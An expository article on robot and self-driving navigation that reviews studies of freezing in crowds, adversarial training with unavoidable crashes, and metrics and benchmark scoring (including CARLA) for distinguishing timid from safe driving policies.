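Trautman first tested the method on more than eight minutes of video filmed above a doorway at ETH Zurich. In each of ten runs, both planners had to find their own path between the start and destination of a real pedestrian who had walked through the crowd. The pedestrians' paths averaged 378 pixels, the cooperative planner's 370, and the noncooperative planner's 403. The noncooperative planner usually went around the outside of the crowd.

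The noncooperative planner's path was 9% longer than the cooperative planner's, a mild form of freezing, but it kept the robot farther from people. Its closest approach to anyone averaged 28 pixels, against 23 for the cooperative planner. The people in the recording could not respond to a robot, which limits what the test can prove. A real pedestrian had already opened each gap, and the planners differed in whether they anticipated it.

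In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a wheeled robot in a dining hall, where people could react to it. The robot crossed six metres of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain at up to 0.3 metres per second. Diners had hardly noticed an earlier version, so the researchers gave the robot the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, and the planners considered the five people most likely to collide with the robot. An operator followed the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of someone and neither was trying to avoid a collision.

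The researchers collected 488 runs over about three months. Besides the noncooperative planner, they tested two cooperative ones. One assumed a single known destination for each person, and the other allowed for several possible destinations, learned from where diners tended to linger. For comparison, they also tested a simple reactive planner that drove straight ahead and chose only its speed, and had six people drive the robot by remote control. The last column of the table gives an estimated total for each cooperative planner if it had faced the same mix of crowd densities as the noncooperative one.

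| Control method | Runs | Runs stopped as unsafe | At the noncooperative planner's mix of densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative planner | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative, one destination | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative, several destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |
| Reactive planner | 80 | none | – |
| Remote control | 85 | none | – |

Trautman and colleagues conclude from the raw figures that the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the better cooperative one. This overstates the cooperative planner's advantage, because 46% of the noncooperative runs were in the four densest crowd bands, compared with 19% of the cooperative runs. After adjusting for crowd density, the ratio is about two to one. That is still a large difference, though some of the bands contain fewer than ten runs.

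Cooperative planning also failed in dense crowds. In the two densest bands, above roughly 0.8 people per square metre, the operator stopped all five runs of the better cooperative planner and 15 of 16 noncooperative runs. The paper's claim that the cooperative planner performs comparably with human drivers near one person per square metre can therefore apply only to the time taken, not to safety. The operator, Trautman, knew which planner was running and had to judge when a collision was imminent. His presence a few metres away may have changed how people walked, although he tried to behave the same way in every run.

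The noncooperative planner mostly failed by creeping along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough, so its caution made it less safe. The reactive planner is a better example of freezing. It considered six speeds from zero to 0.3 metres per second, discarded any with too high a collision risk, and chose the fastest that remained. Above 0.55 people per square metre, it stood still until the crowd thinned. The operator never had to stop it, so it would have ranked level with the human drivers in a test that counted only collisions.

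Stopping also made the robot harder to read. Trautman and colleagues point out that people cannot tell whether a motionless robot has been switched off or is waiting for them. Their cooperative robot kept turning on the spot while it searched for a path, which showed that it wanted to go somewhere. (One diner discovered this and kept stepping in front of it, in what the researchers call the "robot dance".)

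### Later work on crowds

*Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Vemula, Muelling and Oh, 2017) argues that multiplying by a fixed, hand-designed function of distance captures only simple interactions and fails to generalise to complex crowds. Its alternative still predicts everyone's path jointly.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require an explicit model of the interaction. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, took a policy from earlier work on collision avoidance among many robots and ran it in simulated crowds in a corridor, a supermarket and an airport. They counted a robot as frozen if its forward speed stayed below 0.2 metres per second for ten seconds. The learned policy froze in 17%, 10% and 5% of runs in the three settings, compared with 65%, 82% and 84% for a conventional planner.

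Yet it reached its destination in only 20%, 4% and 24% of runs, because in most of the others it lost track of its position on the map. Less freezing is therefore of little use if the robot fails in some other way. Adding a recovery routine that sends a lost robot towards a recognisable place raised the success rate to between 61% and 68%, although the share of frozen runs in the airport rose from 5% to 28%. The conventional planner turned on the spot when it was uncertain about its position, which counts as freezing under the speed rule, so its freezing rate also combines two causes.

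*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) tries to keep the robot out of places where it might freeze. It starts from the fact that a robot that must keep a distance $\Omega$ from every obstacle cannot pass between two people less than $2\Omega$ apart. The software tracks nearby pedestrians with a depth camera and picks out those walking across the robot's route towards it. It predicts where they will be a short time later and draws the smallest convex shape that contains those positions. The robot then turns by the smallest angle that takes it clear of this zone, and passes behind people where it can.

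Sathyamoorthy and colleagues report that the method cut freezing by more than 80% in challenging scenarios and raised success rates by up to 50%. It doesn't rely on cooperation, which helps when people ignore the robot, but the robot needs somewhere else to go. The researchers concede that it is hard to completely avoid freezing without cooperation once a crowd passes a certain density, and they target crowds of up to about one person per square metre.

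### Gaps that open only on request

A vehicle on a road has fewer places to go than a robot in a dining hall. A car on a slip road can slow down early to meet a better gap, the same idea as in *Frozone*, but it cannot go around the motorway traffic, and in dense traffic there may be no gap.

Suppose a queue of cars moves at 5 metres per second (18 km/h) with 5 metres between bumpers. A merging car that is 5 metres long and wants 2 metres of clearance at each end needs a 9-metre gap. If every driver keeps the same distance, even a perfect forecast shows no suitable gap until the queue ends. The car can merge safely only if a driver responds by making room. Slowing to 4 metres per second for four seconds widens the gap to 9 metres and delays that driver by less than a second.

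An interaction-aware planner makes its predictions depend on the ego vehicle's manoeuvre. For each candidate manoeuvre, such as holding position, signalling, or signalling and moving towards the line, it predicts how the nearest drivers would react and scores the combined outcome. In the queue, it would give a low score to an immediate merge and a higher one to signalling while matching the speed of the gap. If the driver behind the gap then slows down, the planner favours moving across when it next replans. In a planner without this link, signalling never improves a plan's score, because the predicted behaviour of other drivers is the same either way.

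Self-play trains the policy among drivers that respond to it. The developer fills the simulated road with copies of the policy, so the merging car and the car that might let it in run the same software. Each copy is penalized for its own collisions. A zero-sum adversary in worst-case training can gain by closing a gap on a merging car, but a self-play driver that does so crashes too and receives the same penalty as the car it hits. Slowing down a little usually reduces its reward far less. The merging car therefore meets drivers who give way when doing so loses them little reward, and it can learn how to get them to give way.

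The drawback of training a policy among copies of itself is that it may learn habits only those copies share. Trautman found a similar problem with reciprocal velocity obstacles, a method in which every robot chooses its speed by the same rule and expects the others to do the same. The method guarantees that robots don't collide with each other. In the dining hall it was unsafe with a single pedestrian, partly because the tracking data were noisy and partly because people don't follow the rule. Successful merging among copies could be equally misleading, so the policy also needs testing with drivers it didn't train with.

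A simple example is two cars approaching each other on a narrow street between rows of parked vehicles, with room for one to pull in halfway along. Both will wait at their ends if each expects the other to keep coming. If each instead expects the other to pull in, they meet nose to nose and one has to reverse. To pass smoothly, one has to give way and the other has to go. Human drivers settle who goes first by flashing their headlights, changing speed or moving towards the kerb, and a self-driving car has to interpret such signals and give its own.

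### How closely the minimax driver resembles the crowd robot

The crowd robot and the minimax driver both stop because they don't account for cooperation, but the omission occurs in different places. The crowd robot's predictions leave cooperation out, and its planner uses those predictions afresh at every step. The minimax driver needn't make explicit predictions. It has learned which actions lead to high reward from experience that included no cooperation.

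The two also differ in their assumptions about others. The noncooperative planner assumes that people will carry on as if the robot weren't there, so an existing gap stays usable. The minimax driver has learned that other road users react to it by closing the gap, so it treats a wide gap as no safer than a narrow one, as in the merge game. It already has a sort of interaction model, in which others respond by getting in its way, so adding the assumption that others respond would not stop it from freezing. It has to learn from traffic in which a fair share of road users respond helpfully.

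Developers could tell the two causes apart by running the policy in ordinary traffic at several densities and recording where it stalls. A crowd robot's trouble should grow with density and disappear when there is plenty of space, as it did for the reactive planner in the dining hall. A driving policy that has learned to expect an adversary's behaviour may also hesitate on a nearly empty road if one other vehicle is close enough to interfere. Hesitation only in heavy traffic would give little reason to think the adversary caused it.

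The ordinary training used as a baseline may also leave out drivers who give way. When the simulator simply plays back recorded traffic, the recorded vehicles can't make room for the ego vehicle, just as the people in the ETH video couldn't make room for the robot. A policy trained on such recordings meets no hostile drivers, but it also never sees anyone slow down because the ego vehicle signalled. It may become timid in dense merges for the same reason the crowd robot did. If an adversarially trained policy is as timid as its baseline, the adversary may not be the cause, and removing it wouldn't help. Replacing the recordings with simulated drivers who respond to the ego vehicle would address the timidity in both policies.

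The remedies only partly transfer to trained policies. A planner that predicts everyone's paths jointly can update its predictions within seconds when a person turns out to be more or less willing to give way than expected. A trained policy can do something similar only if its input includes enough recent history and its training included both drivers who give way and drivers who don't. Training solely against an adversary doesn't reward a policy for telling the two apart.

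### When the other driver does not give way

Expecting cooperation is also dangerous, because another driver may not give way. Trautman's warning about robots that assume everyone will give way matters more for cars, because his dining-hall robot could stop from full speed in about half a second, and a bump at 0.3 metres per second rarely hurts anyone.

Trautman's cooperative planner acts on the most probable joint future without separately weighing how bad the less probable ones would be, a weakness that matters more on roads. If a driver is 90% likely to make room, the planner acts on that future, and the 10% chance that the driver won't has no direct influence on its choice. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes the prediction describes people correctly and add, "presumably, this is untrue". A driving policy needs to account for the harm that could result from a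 wrong prediction. A collision penalty does this when other drivers behave with realistic probabilities.

Watching the other driver reduces the risk but takes time. Suppose that 80% of drivers make room when a car signals. In any given second, a driver who is making room has a 90% chance of visibly slowing, and one who isn't has a 10% chance of appearing to slow for some other reason. If the car sees no slowing for one second, the probability that this driver is making room falls from 80% to 31%. After two seconds without slowing, it is 5%, and the car should give up on that gap.

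Those two seconds take up more road at higher speeds. At 5 metres per second, the car covers 10 metres while it watches and needs another 2 to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². At 30 metres per second, it covers 60 metres and needs another 75. In a slow queue, the car can therefore test whether one driver after another will give way, but on a fast slip road it may get only one or two attempts before the lane ends. The share of drivers who give way can also change, since some may exploit a car they know to be cautious. A policy trained in a courteous simulation would then start with an estimate of 80% that is too high, and with little road left it would have less time to correct it.

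## Training on crashes that no driver could avoid

In the merge game, the ego vehicle can always avoid a crash by waiting, but some simulated attacks are unavoidable. For example, a hostile car in the next lane may swerve into the side of the ego vehicle from half a metre away, too late for braking or steering to help. An adversary rewarded only for collisions is rewarded for producing such attacks, because they succeed whatever the ego policy does. Training on them wastes training time and, under some conditions, can teach the policy to keep away from other traffic.

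### How the learning signal disappears

Many reinforcement learning methods compare the return that follows an action with the average return from the same situation, then make better-than-average actions more likely. The table shows this for two scenes, with an arrival worth 10, a crash worth −100 and a short delay worth −2. In the solvable scene, a car cuts in ahead and only braking avoids a collision. In the unsolvable one, a car alongside swerves into the ego vehicle.

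| Action | Solvable: return | Solvable: difference from average | Unsolvable: return | Unsolvable: difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 8 | +72 | −100 | 0 |
| Steer aside | −100 | −36 | −100 | 0 |
| Carry on | −100 | −36 | −100 | 0 |

In the solvable scene, the update makes braking more likely and the other two actions less likely. In the unsolvable scene, every action scores exactly the average, so the update changes nothing.

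Unavoidable crashes can make a policy timid by affecting an earlier decision, whether to enter the encounter at all. Once a crash is unavoidable, every action has the same return, so training favours none of them. In the merge game, waiting out the episode returns −20, and entering has a higher expected return as long as the chance of a crash is below about 27%. Suppose a half-trained policy still crashes in 25% of solvable encounters. If all encounters are solvable, entering has an expected return of −17.5, so the policy enters and keeps practising. If 4% are unsolvable, its overall chance of a crash rises to 28% and the expected return from entering falls to −20.8. Waiting is then better, and a policy that waits gets little of the practice that would have brought the 25% down.

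A fully trained policy that crashes only in the unsolvable 4% of scenes would get 5.6 for entering, so it would have no reason to wait. A small share of unsolvable scenes therefore does the most harm early in training, when the policy is still poor at the solvable ones.

Driving slowly can also raise the return without preventing the crash. If the developer scales the crash penalty with the square of speed, halving the speed cuts the penalty to a quarter. Discounting also rewards slow driving when it delays the crash. With ten decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of −100 counts as −74 if the crash happens three seconds later. A reward for distance, like the one in ADV-0, works against both incentives.

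Mei and colleagues argue that unavoidable crashes remove the useful signal and so force the policy into overly conservative driving. This combines two effects that an experiment can measure separately. A return that stays the same whatever the policy does should mainly slow down learning, while a policy that avoids encounters should drive more slowly.

### An expert that labels scenarios

Mei and colleagues' remedy is AlignADV, a training system they presented in June 2026. It keeps the adversary's aim of lowering the ego policy's return but adds a condition:

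$$\min_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi_\theta,\phi')\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi,\phi')\ge\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

$J(\pi,\phi')$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in the hostile scenario $\phi'$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the ego policy in training. $\Pi$ is the set of all policies, and $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ is the lowest return that counts as getting through safely. The condition requires that at least one policy, though not necessarily the current one, can get through the scenario safely.

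Nobody can test every possible policy, so AlignADV uses a single rule-based expert driver instead. The expert is given the positions of all other vehicles over the next few moments, and it checks whether its own outline will overlap with any of theirs. If the threat comes from the front or the side, it brakes towards a stop. If a car is approaching fast from behind and the road ahead is clear, it accelerates. Otherwise it follows its lane at a speed close to that of the surrounding traffic. It has no rule for swerving around an obstacle.

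A scenario counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and covers at least 85% of the route. Without the route condition, a scenario could count as solvable just because the expert stayed out of the way.

DenseTNT, a network that predicts how vehicles will move, generates 32 future paths for the hostile car from one second of a recorded scene. The expert drives against each path, and the software then pairs a solvable path with an unsolvable one from the same scene. It skips scenes in which all 32 paths are solvable. If none is solvable, it ranks a path higher when the expert gets noticeably further before failing.

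These pairs are the material for direct preference optimisation, a fine-tuning method that developers also use on language models. The generator learns by reducing the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{G(\tau_w)}{G_{\text{ref}}(\tau_w)}-\beta\log\frac{G(\tau_l)}{G_{\text{ref}}(\tau_l)}\right)\right]$$

$G$ is the probability that the generator assigns to a path, and $G_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the original generator. The preferred path is $\tau_w$ and the rejected one is $\tau_l$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the generator stays tied to the original. The loss falls when the solvable path becomes more likely than it was before fine-tuning, or the unsolvable one less likely. During the ego policy's training, the software still picks the candidate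 path most likely to cause a collision, but from a safer set.

To test the method, Mei and colleagues used 480 nine-second scenes from Waymo's recorded traffic, 382 for training and 98 for testing. Fine-tuning cut the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, which raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The attacks stayed about as dangerous, with the smallest time to collision averaging 0.58 seconds before and after fine-tuning, and the paths remained about as varied.

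These percentages cover all the paths the generator proposed, about 15,360 or 32 for each of the 480 scenes, not just the attacks the policy met in training. The software picks the most collision-prone path in each scene, and there were enough unsolvable paths to put one in every scene, so the unsolvable share among the attacks it used may have been far above 4%. The expert that supplied the training pairs also judged the result, so 99.87% is the share of paths that this expert can handle, which may differ from the share that some driver could handle.

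### What filtering changed

The next table gives the results on the test scenes, first with ordinary recorded traffic and then with hostile cars. The unconstrained adversary is an earlier method called CAT. The last row adds a component that selects which scenes to train on. The ± values show the spread across repeated training runs.

| Training traffic | Crashes, ordinary | Route completion, ordinary | Crashes, hostile | Route completion, hostile |
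|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 73.69% ± 1.99 | 40.31% ± 1.49 | 65.77% ± 1.05 |
| Unconstrained adversary | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 75.73% ± 1.53 | 35.77% ± 1.95 | 67.68% ± 2.39 |
| Solvable adversary | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 77.84% ± 1.14 | 33.27% ± 1.34 | 70.10% ± 1.54 |
| Solvable adversary with chosen scenes | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 79.30% ± 1.54 | 31.37% ± 3.51 | 71.66% ± 1.93 |

Training on solvable attacks gave better results than training on unconstrained ones in every comparison, but the margins are small. In ordinary traffic, the crash rates differ by 1.2 percentage points, which is less than either spread and amounts to about one test scene in 98. The 2.1-point difference in route completion is somewhat more convincing, although the ranges still overlap.

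Learning speed gives better support for the lost-signal argument. The policy needed about 950,000 simulation steps against the unconstrained adversary to bring its crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16%. It needed about 693,000, or 27% fewer, against the solvable adversary. For a similar target in hostile traffic, the reduction was only 6%.

The evidence that unavoidable crashes made the policy conservative is much weaker. In ordinary traffic, the policy covered two points more of the route than a policy trained only on recordings, although one would expect a timid policy to cover less. Mei and colleagues argue that the policy became conservative, but they didn't measure this and report no speeds, braking rates or waiting times.

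Route completion could still miss some over-caution, because a policy that crashes less may cover more of the route even if it drives more slowly. If the runs that crashed covered half the route on average, the crash-free runs covered 79% after training on recorded traffic and 81% after training against the unconstrained adversary. If the crashed runs covered almost none of the route, those figures would be 91% and 90%. The policy may have slowed slightly, but neither calculation suggests that it froze.

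The 85% rule makes the gain from filtering harder to interpret. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 80 metres in the eight seconds after the initial history, so the expert may fall at most 12 metres short of that. Braking to a halt at 6 m/s² and then returning to full speed at 3 m/s² loses 25 metres. Unless the expert can make up the distance, AlignADV labels the attack unsolvable even if a brief stop would have prevented the crash. Filtering therefore removes some scenes in which the car should stop, along with those in which no driver could avoid the crash. Removing the scenes that call for a stop could by itself produce a policy that stops less and travels further.

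Filtering out unsolvable scenes should matter more when developers also choose which scenes the policy practises. AlignADV weights each scene by the current policy's estimated chance of failure. An unsolvable scene would always keep the maximum weight, so it would take up a larger share of practice as the policy improved. If 4% of scenes were unsolvable and the policy succeeded in 85% of the rest, the unsolvable ones would take up 22% of practice. At a success rate of 95%, they would take up 45%. Mei and colleagues compared ways of choosing scenes only with the solvable generator, so their results don't show how large this effect is in practice.

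They cite Feng, Zhu and colleagues' 2026 article in *Nature Communications*, *Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning*, for the claim that unsolvable scenes reduce route completion and efficiency in normal traffic. *Self-driving cars*, University of Michigan Engineering's account of the research, reports that training on near misses as well as crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at the university's test track. The account gives no figures for speed, delay or route completion, so it does not support the claim about efficiency.

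The finding about near misses fits the lost-signal argument. A near miss is solvable, since the vehicle avoided a crash. Comparing it with a crash from a similar situation shows which action made the difference, which a set of unavoidable crashes cannot show. Near misses are also common. Henry Liu, who directs the test facility, told University of Michigan Engineering that they occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing.

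### A teacher that has to pass its own test

*Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) checks that a scenario has a solution by having the adversary demonstrate one, instead of using a fixed expert. The paper calls the adversary the teacher and the policy in training the student. Each scene runs twice from the same starting positions. In one run, the teacher controls the hostile cars and the student controls the others. In the other run, the teacher controls every car. The teacher's reward rises when the student's cars collide and falls when cars collide in the run the teacher controls alone. Staying close to recorded human driving also raises the reward for both teacher and student.

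A teacher that controls every car could gain an unfair advantage by making its hostile cars attack the student's cars and spare its own. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues split the teacher into an adversary and a demonstrator, which has the same kind of network as the student, and only the adversary's input identifies the target car. They also make the hostile cars repeat exactly the same moves in both runs.

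They then removed the solvability term from the teacher's reward, which is the most direct test of unsolvable scenes among these studies. The students controlled simulated vehicles in recorded highway scenes and in more than a hundred hand-designed dangerous scenes with sudden cut-ins and hard braking.

| Teacher's reward | Collisions, dangerous scenes | Collisions, ordinary highway | Distance from the human driver's final position |
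|---|---|---|---|
| With solvability term | 8.78% | 0.00% | 5.79 m |
| Without it | 2.14% | 1.75% | 6.75 m |

Zhang and colleagues describe the student trained without the term as "overly cautious" and report that it made unnecessary, extreme evasive manoeuvres in ordinary highway traffic. It also collided more often there, so its caution did not make it safer. In the dangerous scenes, however, it had only about a quarter as many collisions as the student trained with the term, so a developer who cared only about emergencies would have preferred the unfiltered version.

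The experiment provides less evidence about slow driving, because the distance from the human driver's final position doesn't show whether the student fell behind, got ahead or drifted sideways. The student also had no progress reward, and only the term for resembling recorded driving encouraged it to keep a normal speed. A policy rewarded for covering the route might have reacted differently to the same attacks.

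Solvable scenes can produce slow driving too. Zhang and colleagues used the trained teacher to generate scenes for two complete driving systems, which learned from an expert's demonstrations. One system tracks other road users as separate objects, and the other, called object-free, estimates how likely each patch of road is to be occupied. After training on the teacher's scenes, the object-free system travelled an average distance of 300 on the ordinary highway, about a third less than the 460 it travelled after training on highway data. Its average acceleration, a measure of discomfort, rose from 0.36 to 1.02. It had no highway collisions in either case, so the lost progress did not make it safer there.

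The object-free system's collision rate in the dangerous scenes fell from 52% to zero, and some developers might accept slower driving in return. But the collision rate of the system that tracks objects fell further, from 58% to zero, while its highway distance fell only from 498 to 482, close to the expert's 483. Unsolvable attacks cannot explain the difference between the two systems, because both trained on scenes from the same teacher. Zhang and colleagues report that the object-free system relies more on difficult training scenes and drives more conservatively as a result. A developer who filtered out every unsolvable crash could therefore still end up with a car that drives too cautiously.

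FREA, a 2024 method by Chen, Lei and colleagues, restricts the adversary to an estimated feasible region, the set of situations from which the ego vehicle can still avoid a crash. For example, a car that is approaching a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s² can stop in time if the obstacle is more than 8.3 m away. An adversary restricted to this region may reduce the distance to 9 m but not to 8 m.

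Unlike a test drive by an expert, a feasible region can show at each moment whether an escape still exists. But its boundary is much harder to calculate in traffic with several moving vehicles than in this example, so the method relies on an estimate. An estimated region that is too large lets unavoidable crashes into training, and one that is too small leaves out the hardest scenarios the policy could learn from. Mei and colleagues also object that FREA, unlike AlignADV, doesn't train the generator on whether an ego vehicle actually got through the scenario.

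### Hard cases that one expert rejects

AlignADV's filter has the same boundary problem, because the expert's abilities determine which attacks survive. If the expert brakes but never swerves, the filter rejects scenes in which swerving is the only escape. At 30 metres per second, braking to a stop at 6 m/s² takes 75 metres. Moving two metres sideways takes about 1.4 seconds if the tyres provide 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration, during which the car travels 42 metres. If an obstacle blocks the lane 60 metres ahead and the next lane is free, a driver who steers gets past and the expert crashes. At 10 metres per second, braking takes 8 metres and steering takes 14, so the expert's failure to swerve matters little in slow traffic.

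The filter removed fewer than 600 of some 15,000 candidate paths, but the policy may have lost more useful practice than that small share suggests. The software picks the most collision-prone path in each scene, and many of those picks may have been among the rejected paths. Any rejected path that a better driver could survive would teach manoeuvres that the expert lacks. Mei and colleagues did not test how many of the 606 original cases a more capable driver could survive.

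The expert's success can also be a misleading sign that a scene is solvable, because the expert has information about the future. Suppose that a hostile car alongside gives no sign of swerving until it is too late to react. The expert brakes early and passes the test, so AlignADV labels the scene solvable. The ego policy lacks the expert's information and cannot tell this car from others that will not swerve. If one such car in ten swerves, the policy can avoid every crash only by braking for all ten. A scene that is solvable only with foresight may therefore push the policy towards the same caution as an unsolvable one.

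Zhang and colleagues' demonstrator is a fairer test in this respect because the student could in principle learn anything it can do. The demonstrator also improves during training, so the teacher can gradually propose harder scenes. Its weakness is that the hostile cars repeat their earlier moves without reacting, so a demonstrator that hangs back may pass simply because the attack misses it. The term for resembling human driving discourages this, but the demonstrator is not required to cover a set share of the route.

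For future work, Mei and colleagues suggest replacing their single expert with an ensemble of more advanced ones. If a scene counted as solvable whenever any member got through it, a new member could add scenes to the training set but never remove them. The ensemble would come closer to the original condition, which requires only that some policy can handle the scene. At least one member would need to be able to steer around an obstacle, and all of them should see only what the ego policy sees.

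## How to tell a timid policy from a safe one

Suppose a developer tests three policies on the same 100 km of simulated road in ordinary traffic. Policy A drives 97 km and crashes five times. Policy B drives slowly and covers only 10 km before time runs out, but doesn't crash. Policy C drives 70 km and crashes twice. Policy B ranks best by number of crashes, but a car that never moved would rank equally well.

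### Crashes per kilometre

Dividing by distance gives A 0.052 crashes per kilometre and C 0.029. B's rate is zero, but B drove so little that a zero was likely even for a poor driver. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of driving $d$ kilometres without one is $e^{-\lambda d}$. The highest rate that B's record allows at 95% confidence is the one at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

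$$e^{-\lambda d} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx \frac{3}{d}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10 km, it gives 0.3 crashes per kilometre, almost six times A's actual rate. The last column of the table shows the results of the same reasoning for all three policies.

| Policy | Distance | Crashes | Crashes per km | Highest rate the record allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 km | 5 | 0.052 | 0.11 |
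| B | 10 km | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| C | 70 km | 2 | 0.029 | 0.09 |

If B crashed as often per kilometre as A, it would have a 60% chance of driving 10 km without a crash. B would need to drive about 105 km without a crash to show that its rate is below C's 0.029 crashes per kilometre. The test also doesn't show whether A or C is safer. Because A drove further, it would have at least five of their seven crashes 38% of the time even if the two were equally safe.

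The comparison also depends on whether crashes are counted per hour, per kilometer or per merge. If all three policies drove for four hours, B's record is consistent with at most 0.75 crashes per hour, while A had 1.25, so B is very probably safer per hour. But a parked car would have even fewer crashes per hour, and people use cars to cover distance. Crashes per kilometer can also mislead, because B's 10 km may have been the quiet start of each route, before any merge. Counting crashes per attempted merge would reveal this.

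Published tests often leave out such comparisons. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI analysis of brake control in CARLA*, observe that most studies of risk-aware driving judge a policy by its success rate, reward, reduction in collisions or compliance with constraints. A success rate with a time limit counts a car that never arrives as a failure, but none of the four measures shows how long a car that did arrive kept everyone waiting.

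### Measures of progress

B's route completion is only 10%, against 97% for A, which makes its timidity obvious. But a car that takes three times as long as it should can still finish its route and score well. A crash also lowers route completion by ending the episode early, so developers should report completion separately for runs without a crash.

Freezing shows up in the share of runs that time out, but that share depends on the time limit. A policy that waits 90 seconds at every junction fails under a one-minute limit and passes under a five-minute one.

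Comparing the ego vehicle's speed with that of surrounding traffic reveals milder cases. If nearby vehicles average 12 metres per second and the ego vehicle averages 9, the ratio is 0.75. Averaging hides short hesitations, though. A car that keeps pace for ten minutes except for one needless 20-second wait loses only about 3% of its average speed. A low ratio may also be appropriate when there is a real hazard.

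Time headway is informative only while the car is following another vehicle, so the median during steady following is a better measure than the average over a whole drive. Headway can't be used to detect timidity in a policy that follows normally but won't merge.

Developers can measure how long a policy waits to merge, but leaving out failed attempts makes a policy that fails at hard merges look quicker than one that completes them. Suppose a policy merges after four seconds in eight attempts out of ten and never merges in the other two, which the simulator ends after a minute. The average wait is four seconds over the completed merges, and 15.2 seconds if each failure is counted as 60. Even 15.2 seconds is too low, since the car might never have merged.

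Comparing the share of gaps that a policy refuses with the share that human drivers refuse, at the same gap size and speed, shows whether the traffic or the policy caused a wait. A raw count of refusals is misleading because a car that waits longer sees more gaps, most of them too small for anyone to take. Refusing nine out of ten two-second gaps may be ordinary caution, but refusing the same share of eight-second gaps needs an explanation. The comparison leaves out gaps that would have opened if the car had signalled.

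### Measures of comfort

A timid policy may also brake hard for vehicles that pose no threat. nuPlan (2023), a benchmark built on recorded drives in four cities, has a comfort check with limits derived from the driving of human experts. A car passes if its braking stays below 4.05 m/s², its forward acceleration below 2.40 m/s² and its sideways acceleration below 4.89 m/s². Its jerk must also not exceed 4.13 m/s³ along the direction of travel or 8.37 m/s³ overall, and there are two further limits on turning.

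The check gives each scene a pass or a fail. Braking once at 4.1 m/s² counts the same as ten emergency stops, so the check can't show how often a policy brakes unnecessarily. It also can't distinguish a needless stop from one that saved a pedestrian, since braking at 6 m/s² fails in both cases.

In a simulator, a developer can tell a timid policy from a safe one by rerunning the scene from the moment the car braked, this time with the car holding its speed. If nothing comes close, the braking was unnecessary. The other vehicles have to react realistically in the rerun. Otherwise, it may show a collision that a human driver would have prevented.

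Smooth early braking isn't always better. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) trained a driving network to imitate a rule-based expert that had access to every pedestrian's position and slowed down for people still hidden behind parked cars. When the researchers made the expert brake later and more sharply, when the pedestrian was visible to the network, networks trained on its driving hit about a quarter as many pedestrians. The expert's own rate of hitting pedestrians did not change.

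A parked car meets every comfort limit. Policy B may therefore get a better comfort score than A just by moving less, and dividing by distance again corrects for this. If B brakes hard four times in 10 km and A does so 20 times in 97 km, B's total is much lower, but its rate is 0.4 per kilometre, compared with about 0.2 for A.

### How CARLA scores a drive

Benchmarks combine safety, progress and comfort into one number, and the way they do so determines how well a timid policy ranks. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard that tests driving systems on long routes. Under version 2.0 of the leaderboard, the driving score for a route is the percentage completed, $R$, times an infraction factor $P$. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* gives the factor as

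$$P = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $p_j$ is the factor for each one: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object and 0.7 for running a red light. Comfort plays no part in the score.

A car that commits no infractions but stops for good at 60% of the route scores 60 × 1 = 60. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle also scores 60, from 100 × 0.6. If it hits a second vehicle, its score drops to 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36, well below the score of the car that stopped.

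The length of the routes matters just as much. Policies A, B and C could cover their 100 km as a hundred 1 km routes or as one 100 km route. The figures in the table hold if the policies hit only vehicles and crash at most once on each short route. The table also includes the rule that replaced this one in 2025.

| Policy | Hundred short routes, either rule | One long route, old rule | One long route, current rule |
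|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 8 | 22 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 69 | 25 | 29 |

On short routes, each crash lowers only one result out of a hundred, so A easily outscores the policy that barely moved. On the long route under the old rule, five crashes together multiply A's score by 0.08, which drops it below the other policy's score.

### Stopping to raise the score

Competitors noticed this. Zimmerlin and colleagues worked out where their own driver should stop. If each kilometre multiplies the infraction factor by $I$ on average, a driver that completes a fraction $x$ of a route $L$ kilometres long can expect a score of about

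$$100\,x\,I^{Lx}$$

The first factor grows with distance while the second shrinks, and the product is greatest at $x = 1/(L\ln(1/I))$. With their estimates of 10.3 km for $L$ and 0.43 for $I$, the best stopping point was 11.5% of the route, or 1.18 km. Finishing the route was best only if $I$ was at least 0.907, which means losing less than a tenth of the score per kilometre.

Zimmerlin and colleagues tested a driving policy on CARLA's long validation routes with and without an instruction to stop after 1.5 km. The policy completed 68.5% of the distance and scored 0.96 out of 100 without the instruction, but completed 11.5% and scored 5.10 with it. When they kept the test town out of the training data, the instruction raised the score from 1.08 to 3.73. They say the gain reflects no improvement in driving.

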